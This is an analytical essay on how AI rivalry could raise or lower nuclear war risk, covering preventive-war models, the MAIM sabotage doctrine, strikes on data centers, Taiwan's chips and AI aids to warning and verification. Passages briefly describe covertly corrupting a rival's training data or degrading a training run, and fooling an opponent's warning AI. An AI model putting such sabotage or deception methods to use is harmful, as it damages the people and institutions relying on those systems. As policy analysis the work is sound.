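Suppose the rising state would win a war 40% of the time today and 70% of the time soon, and a war would destroy a tenth of the disputed value. The declining state can expect 54% of that value if it fights now (60% × 90%). If it waits, the rising state can insist on 63% (70% × 90%), which leaves the declining state 37%. So the declining state attacks, although a permanent 60–40 split in its favor would have been better for both. If war would destroy 30% of the value instead, the declining state can expect 42% from fighting now and 51% from waiting, so it does not attack.

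Powell's condition assumes that the declining state keeps everything saved by avoiding war, which makes peace easier to sustain. In Fearon's original model, the rising state makes the demands and keeps those savings, so a smaller shift can cause a war.

Whether a shift in power leads to war also depends on its speed. Suppose the same 30-point shift happens steadily, leaders value next year's benefits 5% less than this year's, and a tenth of the value is at risk. Powell's reasoning then implies that war is unavoidable if the shift takes less than about six years. If it takes ten years, the rising state could keep the peace by making large concessions while it is still weak.

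A rising state can also give away some of its new strength. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation", in which a power that gained territory let its rivals gain some too, as a way to avoid being attacked. A country with a lead in AI could similarly share its models or chips. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* argues that national pride can make leaders reluctant to trade away autonomy even when coordination requires it, which is a reason to doubt that they would accept such deals.

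### What nuclear weapons change

Nuclear weapons raise the cost of war. Suppose a conventional war would destroy a tenth of the disputed value and a nuclear war would destroy all of it:

| Chance that the war turns nuclear | Expected loss | Smallest shift in power that would justify attacking |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 11 points |
| 10% | 19% | 23 points |
| 30% | 37% | 59 points |
| 50% | 55% | No shift is large enough |

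A nuclear war would do far more harm than losing any disputed territory, so in most disputes a much smaller chance of escalation than the table shows would remove the motive for war. The table is more accurate for leaders who believe that a rival's AI threatens their country's survival, because they think they have almost as much to lose from that AI as from a nuclear war.

The risk of nuclear escalation deters leaders only to the extent that they recognize it. If they are sure they can keep a war conventional, a 12-point shift in power is enough to make them attack, even if the real chance of escalation is 30%. Most of the nuclear risk from power shifts therefore comes from governments that underestimate the chance of escalation.

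Nuclear weapons also reduce how much a rising state can demand. Fearon returned to the subject in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection. He likens conflicts between major powers before 1945 to wrestling matches, and those between nuclear powers to auctions in which states bid with risk instead of strength. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its arsenal makes it fairly safe from invasion, and American superiority has not stopped its weapons program. Fearon concludes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term he uses for everything from current models to superintelligence, would give a country little leverage over a nuclear-armed rival.

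*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* uses Fearon's 1995 paper to reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that commitment problems create a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence. The disagreement is mostly about whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent. If it couldn't, the weaker state could still refuse demands, and Δ would stay small however rich its rival became.

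Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, focus on whether AGI would break nuclear deterrence. They take AGI to mean highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. They argue that the winner of the AI race will not "rule the world" if deterrence survives, but that everyone will be in danger, whoever wins, if it breaks, because states will take desperate measures to keep a nuclear threat. States might delegate launch authority, or threaten to set off a hidden stockpile on their own soil and cause a nuclear winter, which no missile defense could prevent.

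Even with deterrence intact, Goldstein and Salib expect the leading state to fight more proxy wars, since it would usually win them. They think this might not add much risk of all-out nuclear war as long as the leader doesn't invade nuclear-armed states. That understates the risk, because if the number of proxy wars tripled and each was still as likely to escalate, the nuclear risk from them would triple.

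### How large and lasting an AI lead could be

Pruet and colleagues cite economic modeling by the research group Epoch AI, in which world productivity doubles in three years, or grows about 26% a year, if AGI takes only 2,500 times as much computing to train as the largest models so far. If one country reached this rate while its rival grew at 3%, a six-month delay before the rival adopted the same technology and matched that rate would enlarge the leader's economy relative to the rival's by 11%. A two-year delay would enlarge it by 50%. A ten-year delay would multiply the ratio by 7.5, which is still only half of America's existing fifteenfold economic advantage over Russia.

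Military power could shift faster than these figures suggest if AI produced a decisive new weapon, but someone would still have to build the weapon, and armed forces would have to learn to use it. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, expects AGI to take more than a few years to spread through major economies and militaries. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) finds that a country would not automatically turn AGI into geopolitical dominance, and that AGI might not be cost-effective for some uses.

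Rivals may also catch up quickly. Pruet and colleagues observe that few countries produce the most advanced models, although many groups are not far behind. If further progress needs vastly more computing, only the United States and perhaps China could continue, and their lead over everyone else would last. If progress doesn't need that much computing, China could follow closely behind American companies and copy what works. Mueller thinks Beijing might prefer this strategy to attacking. CNAS advises Washington to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first.

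RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues) sets out eight possible futures. According to a summary on geopolitic.ro (2025), who gains power depends partly on how centralized AI development is. In "The New '90s", centralized development strengthens the United States and leaves others behind. In "Cold War 2", decentralized development strengthens its rivals, especially China. The commitment problem is worse on the way to "The New '90s" because the other powers have the most to lose by waiting.

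The danger remains even if rivals can copy AGI quickly, because the leader can then become the declining state. A country that alone has AGI may be tempted to fight before its rivals get it too and its advantage shrinks. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge war more likely to begin as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one, though they consider both unlikely. According to a later version of the paper, quoted in the newsletter Import AI, the danger is greatest if leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for the first country.

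### What rivals can see and believe

A state fights a preventive war only if it expects power to shift against it. According to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, China can probably follow American AI projects closely because American companies lack the security to keep it out. But IAPS also says that more influential figures in China than in America doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. Leaders with such doubts have less reason to attack. If they see a 20% chance of a 50-point shift and an 80% chance of no shift, the expected shift is only 10 points, too small to justify even a conventional war that destroys a tenth of the disputed value.

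Doubt can fade quickly, though, and leaders can also overestimate AI's power. Mueller argues that beliefs about AI matter more for deterrence than its actual capabilities. A government that believes the winner of the AI race will rule the world has a motive for war even if that belief is false.

Secrecy creates a separate danger. In 1904, Russia refused to compromise with Japan because it underestimated the Japanese military. Fearon explains that Japan could not correct the mistake because Russia would have dismissed Japan's claims as bluffing, and revealing Japan's plans would have ruined them. A state with a secret AI-designed weapon would face the same difficulty. Pruet and colleagues warn that research inside a small data center could be almost impossible for an adversary to observe.

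More openness would help with that problem but would not solve the commitment problem. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it learned what Hitler wanted.

### The historical record

Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Even if Taylor was right, his claim covers only wars, so it doesn't show how often shifts in power lead to war. It would be equally true if five shifts had occurred and all had led to war, or if a hundred had occurred and 95 had passed peacefully.

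The Harvard political scientist Graham Allison tried to count peaceful cases as well as wars. He found 16 times in the past 500 years when a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war. Critics object that he chose the cases himself, and that famous rivalries tend to be the violent ones. It is also often unclear which state was rising. Allison treats Japan as the rising power in 1941, but Japan attacked the United States after an American oil embargo that was set to weaken its military.

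Both of his cases from the nuclear era, the Cold War and the rise of reunified Germany, ended without a war between the rivals. A third case is the 1940s, when the United States held back from war during its nuclear monopoly even though it could expect the monopoly to end. Two or three cases can't establish a rate, but they fit the view that nuclear weapons weaken the motive for preventive war. None involved a shift as fast as some forecasters expect from AI.

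### Taiwan's chips

Taiwan is the most concrete link between AI rivalry and a possible war between the United States and China. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and American export controls limit China's access to the best of them. Nuclear experts gave a Chinese invasion of Taiwan a 25% chance by 2030. Beijing claimed the island long before chips were made there, so chips are at most an additional motive for invading.

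Taiwan's chip factories could be a motive for a Chinese attack because stopping their production would slow American AI. The effect would take time, since chips already in data centers would keep working. If American computing capacity doubled every year, a two-year halt would leave it at a quarter of what it would otherwise have been, but no lower than when the halt began. An attack would therefore make most sense to a Chinese government that expected the decisive advances to be several years away.

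Taiwan's chip industry also gives Beijing reasons not to invade. Chinese industry buys many Taiwanese chips, and the factories depend on foreign machines, software and engineers, so China probably couldn't run them if it captured them. American dependence on the factories makes the United States more likely to defend Taiwan. This discourages an invasion, but it also makes any invasion that does happen more likely to become a war between nuclear powers.

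The balance will change as other countries build their own chip factories. If American plants could replace Taiwan's, attacking the island would do less to slow American AI, and Washington would have less reason to fight for it. The most dangerous period would be when China no longer needed Taiwanese chips but the United States still did.

AI could also change how a war is fought. Fearon thinks better targeting might help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack. But he guesses that AI would favor defenders overall, because an invader has to expose its forces as it advances. The available evidence doesn't settle whether AI would make an attack on Taiwan more or less attractive.

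### How much nuclear risk these shifts could add

The 2024 survey of nuclear experts suggests that this channel accounts for a limited share of nuclear risk. Its specialists on the United States and China gave a war between the two countries a 15% chance of being the main cause of a nuclear catastrophe. If a large AI-driven shift in power doubled the risk from that rivalry and left other sources of risk unchanged, total nuclear risk would rise by 15%. If such a shift had a 20% chance of happening by 2100, it would account for about 3% of the total risk. With a 30% chance and a fourfold increase in the risk from the rivalry, it would account for 12%.

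About 5% seems reasonable. The evidence on deterrence supports the low end, but the survey looked only as far as 2045, and a large shift could also alarm Russia. The 5% excludes wars that begin because AI has made a state's retaliatory forces vulnerable, which the earlier counterforce estimate covers.

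## Attacks on AI projects and how they could turn nuclear

A state that fears a rival's AI could attack only the data centers, power supplies or software behind it, without starting a general war. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect great powers to carry out or threaten such attacks. They propose turning the threat into a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

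Their argument starts from superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A country with sole control of it might invent weapons faster than anyone could respond, and a country that lost control of it would endanger everyone. Rivals would find both outcomes intolerable, so they would sabotage any project that seemed close to success. If every government expected sabotage, none would try to gain a monopoly.

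Under nuclear deterrence, states threaten to retaliate after an attack, but under MAIM they threaten to attack first. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, accepts this difference and compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. Michael Mazarr of RAND considers the difference a fundamental flaw. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that the Cold War did not become open war because neither side could launch a successful first strike, whereas MAIM is based on such strikes.

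### What the target would do at each step

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of escalating actions that begins with espionage. Great powers already spy on each other constantly, so spying on AI companies is unlikely to start a war. The target would probably tighten security, which would leave its rivals less certain about its progress.

In covert sabotage, an insider could corrupt training data, or hackers could degrade a training run so that the finished model performs badly. The precedent is Stuxnet, the computer worm that secretly damaged Iranian centrifuges until security researchers discovered it in 2010. Because training runs also fail for ordinary reasons, a target might never notice such an attack, or might blame a rival for an ordinary failure. Attacks subtle enough to go unnoticed may achieve less. Karl Mueller, in the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, writes that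 some attacks on AI would cost so little that a state might try them even with a small chance of success.

Overt cyberattacks could shut down a data center's cooling system or a nearby power plant. That plant may also supply homes and hospitals, and the attacker can't be sure how far a blackout will spread. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that American generals have indicated they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They use this to show that a vague threat can deter, but it also means that a cyberattack alone could provoke nuclear retaliation.

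Physical strikes on data centers are the next step, though Hendrycks and colleagues think they would probably be unnecessary. The threat of retaliation in kind might not deter them, because a state that is losing the AI race might gladly lose its own data centers to destroy the leader's, which Mueller likens to trading a rook for a queen. The target would therefore have to threaten something worse. Mueller expects nuclear arsenals to discourage large attacks, but he also thinks a nuclear response is very unlikely below some level of violence, and neither side knows exactly where that level lies.

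The location of data centers affects this threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues want them far from cities, so that a strike would kill few people. That would also make a strike more tempting. Mueller mentions the opposite approach, placing likely targets near civilians to make threats of retaliation more believable.

Iran has shown that data centers are easy to damage. The day after the United States and Israel began their 2026 campaign against it, Iran attacked American data centers in the Gulf with drones. Amazon's facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain were still mostly offline more than six months later (Hindustan Times, *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, 2026). In July, Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026).

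CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) describes Iran's attacks on data centers as part of a strategy of inflicting economic pain, and Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) stresses that the facilities also served the American military. Iran was not trying to slow an AI project. The United States did not respond with nuclear weapons, but that is poor evidence of how it would respond to a missile attack on a data center in Texas, because the Gulf buildings were company property abroad and the United States was already bombing Iran.

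At the top of the escalation ladder, a state threatens targets unrelated to AI. By then the conflict would be hard to tell apart from any other war between great powers.

### Red lines, visibility and the incentive to strike early

MAIM can deter a government only if it knows roughly what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose to draw the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. *Refining MAIM*, a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that the red lines are unclear and that rivals couldn't monitor them. A laboratory could hand its research over to AI one task at a time, so there might be no single day on which it crossed the line, and its data center would look the same from outside before and after.

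Another objection, made by David Abecassis, is that a recursion could be over in days or weeks, before rivals could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years, and that inspections could support earlier red lines with wider safety margins. Mazarr doubts that there will be a decisive moment. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields, with years of testing and manufacturing before a discovery changes the military balance. If he is right, states will have less reason to attack, and those that want to will find it harder to choose when.

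*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* focuses on how little rivals can see of each other's progress. A government might attack a project that was years from success, or miss one that was about to succeed. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility could lead to mistaken attacks, but they say the race causes this danger whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. That is a reasonable defense of their proposal, but it doesn't change AI's share of nuclear risk, since both the race and the doctrine would disappear if AI research hit a dead end.

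The RAND critics also argue that MAIM encourages early attacks, because a state that reached superintelligence before anyone hit it could prevent later ones. The threat may not slow the leader down either, since stopping voluntarily would leave it about as badly off as losing the project to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that limited sabotage would at least push a determined state toward safer methods and force it to spend money on protection. They also concede that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models. Given Russia's nuclear arsenal, this may be the most dangerous case they discuss.

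An attack's chance of success depends on how concentrated the computing is. Hendrycks and Khoja say the most advanced projects need data centers too large and hot to bury easily. Mazarr says neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Both could be right, since one training run might occupy a few very large buildings while the country's other chips are elsewhere.

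Chip production limits how long a strike would delay an AI project. Suppose a country's computing capacity doubles every year and an attack destroys half of it. The country is at first a year behind schedule. If its supply of new chips continues as planned, it is only five months behind after one year and about two months behind after two, because the new chips soon outnumber the lost ones. Destroying 90% of the capacity sets it back more than three years at first, but only ten months a year later. The country could also keep copies of its models elsewhere. An attacker that wanted a lasting delay would have to strike repeatedly or destroy the chip factories too.

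Protecting an AI project makes it a less inviting target, but a rival that can no longer sabotage it quietly may conclude that only a large strike would work. Hendrycks and colleagues discourage heavy fortification for this reason. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, April 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry resilient enough to ride out an attack. The Emirates are considering underground data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

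### What attacks on nuclear programs achieved

In June 1981, Israel bombed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad before it began operating. Iraq did not strike back at the time, but it later pursued the secret enrichment program that inspectors uncovered in 1991. In September 2007, Israel destroyed a reactor in the Syrian desert and did not publicly acknowledge it for more than a decade. Israel's silence, along with Syria's denial that the building was a reactor, made it easier for the Syrian government to avoid retaliating.

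Iran's program was larger and more dispersed, and bombing it once was not enough. Israel and the United States attacked it in June 2025. Murphy (2026) reported in *IAEA calls on Iran to 're-engage' as West pressures it with resolution* that, a year later, Iran had still not told the International Atomic Energy Agency what had happened to the bombed sites or to the uranium stored there, some of it enriched nearly to bomb grade. By then a second, much longer campaign had begun.

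In August 2026, five months into that campaign, the main sites were badly damaged, but Iran may still have had enough material for up to ten bombs if it was processed further, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) reported that Donald Trump was also threatening to hit another site, Pickaxe Mountain. International Business Times' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Cannot Verify Iran's Underground Nuclear Plant* (2026) reported that in November inspectors could not verify an underground plant and the status of 441 kilograms of uranium was in question.

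The attackers damaged the equipment they could find in Iran but lost track of material that Iran could move. An attack on an AI project would probably have the same result. It would destroy the data centers, but the project would move its researchers and copies of its models somewhere harder to monitor.

### Why a nuclear-armed target is different

Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when their nuclear programs were attacked. When powerful states considered attacking a major rival's program, they usually held back. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that American officials considered crippling China's program in the early 1960s. The United States did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. Soviet officials discussed a similar attack in 1969, after border clashes with China, but did not carry it out.

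Russia and Pakistan both showed restraint after the 2025 attacks on their bases. This is the closest available evidence, and it suggests that one limited strike on a data center would probably not lead to nuclear war, although in both cases fighting had already begun.

A bigger attack would be more dangerous, partly because it could involve long-range missiles. China could use them to reach data centers in the American interior, but American warning systems could not tell before impact whether the warheads were nuclear or conventional. Smuggled drones would avoid that problem, but entanglement would remain a danger if the data center also handled military communications or intelligence.

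Repeated strikes also add to the danger. If each round had a 10% chance of leading to nuclear catastrophe, three rounds would have a 27% chance. Israel and the United States could strike Iran again because Iran could not retaliate on a comparable scale.

### How likely governments are to attack

Mazarr sees little sign that either Washington or Beijing is thinking in MAIM's terms. American officials assume that their country is ahead and will stay ahead. Most reports on Chinese official thinking describe a gradual contest in which widespread use of AI matters as much as having the best model.

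Burdette and Demelash also consider a preventive war over AI unlikely. They base their analysis on four factors, quoted in Import AI: the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, how much it would harm the attacker, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. A strike on a nuclear-armed state's AI industry does badly on effectiveness and harm to the attacker.

But beliefs could change quickly. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith 2025) reports that in RAND exercises about the arrival of artificial general intelligence, participants who thought it would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive American response that would bypass the government's normal procedures. AI companies encourage such beliefs. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writing that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable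 advantage". Mueller advises whichever country is ahead not to oversell AI's military potential to a nervous rival, but he recognizes that companies have a strong incentive to exaggerate it because that attracts investment.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a nuclear-armed state sees a rival approaching a decisive lead in AI before 2100, a 5% chance that it then physically attacks the rival's AI projects, and a 10% chance that the attack leads to a nuclear catastrophe. Multiplying the three, we find that this route would add 0.15 percentage points to the century's risk.

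None of these numbers comes from data. The ranges below are also judgments, and the last column changes one number at a time:

| Step | Value used | Plausible range | Added risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state sees a rival's decisive lead coming | 30% | 10–60% | 0.05–0.30 |
| It attacks the rival's AI projects physically | 5% | 1–20% | 0.03–0.60 |
| The attack leads to a nuclear catastrophe | 10% | 2–30% | 0.03–0.45 |

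Halving any of the three numbers halves the result, so the one with the widest range matters most. That is the probability of a decision to attack. The nearest precedent is the Gulf strikes, but Iran had other aims. The chance of nuclear catastrophe is almost as uncertain. Even if it were 30%, two cases like those of 2025 would both end without a catastrophe about half the time.

The added risk ranges from 0.002 percentage points, if all three numbers are at the bottom of their ranges, to 3.6 if all are at the top. The top figure is especially unlikely, because leaders who saw a 30% chance of nuclear catastrophe would rarely attack. A government would have to badly misjudge the danger to go ahead.

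The calculation leaves out cyberattacks, which are more likely than bombing but less likely to escalate. With a 50% chance of serious cyber sabotage in place of the 5%, and a 1% chance of catastrophe in place of the 10%, cyberattacks would add another 0.15 percentage points. The calculation also leaves out attacks by a leading state that wants to preserve its monopoly.

If the yearly risk implied by the nuclear experts' median forecast for 2045 held until 2100, the total risk of nuclear catastrophe would be about 16%. Physical attacks on AI projects would account for about 1% of that risk, and cyberattacks for another 1%. The superforecasters' total is much lower, about 3.5%, and physical attacks alone would account for 4% of it, but people who think nuclear war that unlikely would presumably also give the last step a probability below 10%. About 2% seems a reasonable share for this channel.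 Some of it overlaps with the 5% for shifts in national power, since bombing a rival's data centers is one way to start a preventive war.

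## Ways AI could lower the risk of nuclear war

Many of the advances that could help start a nuclear war could also help prevent one. For example, software that sorts sensor data can catch false warnings as well as produce them, and satellites that find missile launchers can help verify compliance with a treaty as well as guide an attack. The evidence that AI can help in these ways is strongest for narrow technical tasks and weakest for the changes that would lower the risk most.

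### Fewer false alarms

The U.S. Space Force tracks more than 6,500 possible missile events a month, with about 1,200 false ones for every real one. *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023) describes a machine-learning filter that classifies each track using features such as speed and altitude. In a test on more than 100,000 real and false tracks, it removed 80% of the false ones and kept all the real ones.

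Operators would still see about 240 false tracks for every real one. They already dismiss nearly all false tracks long before a president hears of them, so cutting false tracks by 80% would not cut the risk of a mistaken launch by 80%. The test is also weak evidence about whether the filter would miss a real attack. If the test contained the usual mix of real and false tracks, only about 83 were real, and a filter that misses 3% of real launches would have an 8% chance of catching all 83.

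AI could also detect broken equipment by noticing sensor readings that don't fit the normal pattern. Agahi considers this especially useful because technical failures caused several past false alarms. But an enemy can study the software. Geist and Lohn warn that an attacker might find a pattern of launches that an AI system classifies as safe, and conclude that a strike would not bring retaliation.

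*Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 32 specialists, describes one safeguard: having several different models vote on each warning. If three models each raise a false alarm in 1% of cases and err independently, at least two will raise one together in only 0.03% of cases. If half of each model's false alarms come from a flaw that all three share, the figure is at least 0.5%. Shared flaws are a concern because developers would have to train the models on simulated attacks, and models trained on the same simulations may make the same mistakes.

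If inadvertent wars make up 15% of nuclear risk and future AI prevents a fifth of them, the total risk would fall by 3%. The Space Force filter doesn't count toward that figure, because engineers could build it before AI reached its late-2026 level.

### Intelligence, decision time and cyber defense

By mid-1983, Soviet leaders believed that the United States was preparing a nuclear attack, according to the World Economic Forum's *How AI could increase the risk of nuclear war*. Petrov's false alarm came that September. Better intelligence about American intentions would have made such an alarm easier to dismiss.

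AI might provide such intelligence by tracking whom a rival's leaders talk to and who influences them, but only if the leaders leave traces. One specialist Shaw and colleagues interviewed said Russian nuclear decision-making became very hard to read during the COVID-19 pandemic because Putin was afraid of germs and avoided people.

Geist and Lohn describe how better intelligence could also reduce arsenals. If nobody can prepare an attack in secret, a nuclear power needs smaller forces to reassure its allies, and those smaller forces are less threatening to its rivals. For this to work, both sides need equally good intelligence, neither can want to attack, and officials must be right to trust the system's output. A state that falls behind in intelligence would feel more exposed than before.

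Accurate information can also remove a reason for restraint. Pruet and colleagues point out that a clearer view of a rival can encourage a government to attack by convincing it that it would win. Accurate information can also expose a bluff that deters an attack. Denis Healey, a British defense minister during the Cold War, thought a 5% chance of American retaliation was enough to deter the Soviet Union from attacking Europe. An AI system that convinced Soviet leaders that the real chance was zero, even if it was correct, would have made an attack more likely.

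Faster analysis could give leaders more time to decide. If a missile takes 25 minutes to arrive and AI cuts the time needed to check the warning from ten minutes to five, a president has 20 minutes left instead of 15. The gain disappears if the missile comes from a submarine near the coast, and commanders might use the extra minutes to prepare a faster response. Leaders gain much more time if they trust their forces and communications to survive. One way to build that trust is to use many small, easily replaced military satellites instead of a few large ones, but this depends more on cheap rockets than on AI.

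AI can help defend NC3 by finding software flaws before intruders do, but the people who run nuclear forces are also targets. An attacker could use personal data to deceive or blackmail them one by one. Someone interviewed by Shaw and colleagues imagined a campaign that takes years to prepare and disables a tenth or more of a retaliatory force. A possible defense, so far only a proposal by Shirley Ann Jackson, a former president of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, is to create fake online identities for missile officers, so that approaching a decoy would expose the campaign.

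Edward Geist expects AI to make it easier to plant false data than to detect it. That would be bad for warning systems but good for submarines and mobile missiles, which depend on deception to survive.

### Verifying arms control

Russia opposes intrusive inspections, so a successor to New START may have to do without them. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) proposes keeping the treaty's limits and checking them by satellite. AI can already detect and classify aircraft in satellite radar images, which the paper illustrates with images of the Russian air base at Dyagilevo. Governments could make the job easier by opening silo doors when a satellite passes overhead, painting codes on mobile launchers, or uncovering the warheads on a missile so that satellites can count them. A satellite can't tell a real warhead from a decoy, but the count would still set an upper limit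 on the number of real ones.

Countries have relied on remote monitoring before. The United States never ratified the 1979 SALT II treaty, but both superpowers observed its limits until 1986, using satellites and other intelligence to watch each other.

AI could also help settle disputes about very small nuclear tests. The global monitoring network for the test ban treaty reliably detects explosions above 100 tons of TNT, but Washington has accused Russia and China of conducting tests far below that. *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (de Troullioud de Lanversin, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated 66 million such tests and the gamma rays their debris would emit, then trained models to estimate the size of the explosion from the gamma rays. For yields within 100 grams of a one-kilogram threshold, the best model correctly identified whether a test was above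 or below the threshold more than 95% of the time. A second model estimated the yield with an average error of 12.4%, up to a year after the test.

Nobody has tried this method on a real test. The simulated detector sits 20 centimeters from the steel vessel that contains the explosion, so inspectors would need access to some of the most secret sites in the world. The major powers interpret the treaty as prohibiting any self-sustaining chain reaction, and inspectors can't tell from yield alone whether one occurred. Governments might therefore have to agree on a maximum yield before they could use the method.

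The possible benefit is modest. In the 2024 survey, the median nuclear expert expected the risk of catastrophe to fall by 10% if every nuclear state ratified the test ban. If better verification made ratification by all of them ten percentage points more likely, it would lower the risk by 1%.

Monitoring can also weaken a state's military security, a problem that *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) calls the transparency-security trade-off. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is so rare because the access that shows a state is keeping its promises can also show its rival where to attack. Silos are the easy case because they are large, fixed and visible anyway, but mobile missiles are much harder. An inspector needs to count them only every few weeks, without knowing where each one was a few minutes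 ago, as an attacker must. But satellites that could reliably detect a hidden launcher could probably also help to destroy it.

A different kind of agreement would avoid some of this problem. Geist and Lohn describe RAND modeling in which destroying a mobile launcher could take three large submarine-launched warheads, even with a flight time of ten minutes, but only one or two nuclear cruise missiles fired from nearby. Rivals could therefore agree to keep nuclear cruise missiles a certain distance away, which would protect the launchers without requiring anyone to reveal where they are.

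Perry World House thinks AI could be a better starting point for negotiations than nuclear arsenals, because governments are already interested in managing its risks. It also expects militaries to adopt AI slowly enough that an agreement would stay relevant for years. The two sides would still have to find shared interests and trust each other to comply, and most nuclear diplomacy is stuck on those two problems.

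### Advice and forecasts in a crisis

A language model could suggest a compromise that neither side had considered, or predict how a rival would react to it. Peters (2026), in *AI in the nuclear fight?*, argues that AI could help officials understand how a crisis might escalate, as long as humans decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The experimental evidence so far is not encouraging, since no model chose to make a concession in Payne's 21 simulated crises. Those models were playing to win, though, and a model instructed to find a settlement might behave differently.

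Forecasting has a better record. Pruet and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI had become about as accurate as experts at predicting world events. This might help diplomats anticipate a mobilization or border clash. But nuclear war is too rare for anyone to check forecasts of it. Suppose one program gives every crisis a 1% chance of nuclear war and another gives it 0.1%. The chance that fifty crises in a row pass without nuclear war is 61% if the first program is right and 95% if the second is, so even a record that long would barely distinguish them. A forecast of war can also make war more likely if both governments see it and each decides to strike first.

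Geist and Lohn discuss the more radical idea of giving a rival a copy of the program that advises one's own leaders. The rival could then see which actions would lead the program to recommend escalation, which would make miscalculation less likely. But the rival could also take actions that fall just short of triggering that recommendation, or look for ways to trick the program.

### Growth, missile shields and the end of nuclear rivalry

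Some possible benefits of transformative AI are much larger, but the case for them rests entirely on argument.

Economic growth could give countries more to lose from war. In Powell's model, if a war would destroy 20% of the disputed value instead of 10%, the shift in power needed to justify attacking rises from 11 points to 25. AI could also reduce conflict over resources by finding substitutes for scarce materials. But a country that no longer depends on imports also has less to lose from breaking with its suppliers. Pruet and colleagues argue, for example, that Germany slowly destabilized alliances by finding a way to make explosives without natural saltpeter. Wealth also would not necessarily settle disputes over territory or status, and the dispute over Taiwan involves both.

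A missile shield that stopped every warhead would prevent nuclear catastrophe whatever caused the launch. An imperfect shield can make a first strike more tempting. Suppose a rival has 1,000 warheads, a first strike would destroy 95% of them, and damage depends only on how many land. The last column applies the earlier rule for when striking first reduces a country's expected losses:

| Shield | Warheads that land if the rival strikes first | Warheads that land if the rival can only retaliate | Chance of attack above which striking first reduces losses |
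|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| Stops 90% of any attack | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Stops up to 45 warheads | 955 | 5 | 0.5% |

The 90% shield saves many lives without changing the threshold. The fixed-capacity shield barely helps against a full attack but lowers the threshold tenfold. Real shields are more like the fixed-capacity one, because they have a limited number of interceptors.

Defending only the missile silos avoids this problem. Russia has been developing a system called Mozyr that would make incoming warheads explode a short distance from a silo, so the missile inside survives. Such a system protects a country's ability to retaliate but leaves its cities exposed, so its rival can still retaliate too.

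Finally, one country or coalition could gain a large enough lead in AI to end nuclear rivalry. It might disarm its rivals, or offer them security and a share of AI's benefits if they give up their weapons. A coalition could probably make that offer credible more easily, since its members could hold one another to it. But rivals who see the lead coming have a motive to attack first, and the winner could still have an accident with its own arsenal or a civil war over it. Geist and Lohn note that a benevolent superintelligence could prevent nuclear war altogether, while a hostile one would have many other ways to kill people besides nuclear weapons.

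### Who expects AI to help

For Geist and Lohn's 2018 paper, RAND held three workshops, with 16, 19 and 15 participants, where specialists in AI and in nuclear weapons considered the period up to 2040. Three broad views emerged. "Complacents" thought the problems were too complex and the data too scarce for AI to change much, apart from some gains in efficiency and transparency. "Alarmists" thought that even AI that barely worked would frighten rivals, and many of them wanted to keep AI out of nuclear decisions completely. "Subversionists" expected states to trick one another's AI, which they thought could calm a government confident it could hide its missiles, or embolden one confident it could hide an attack.

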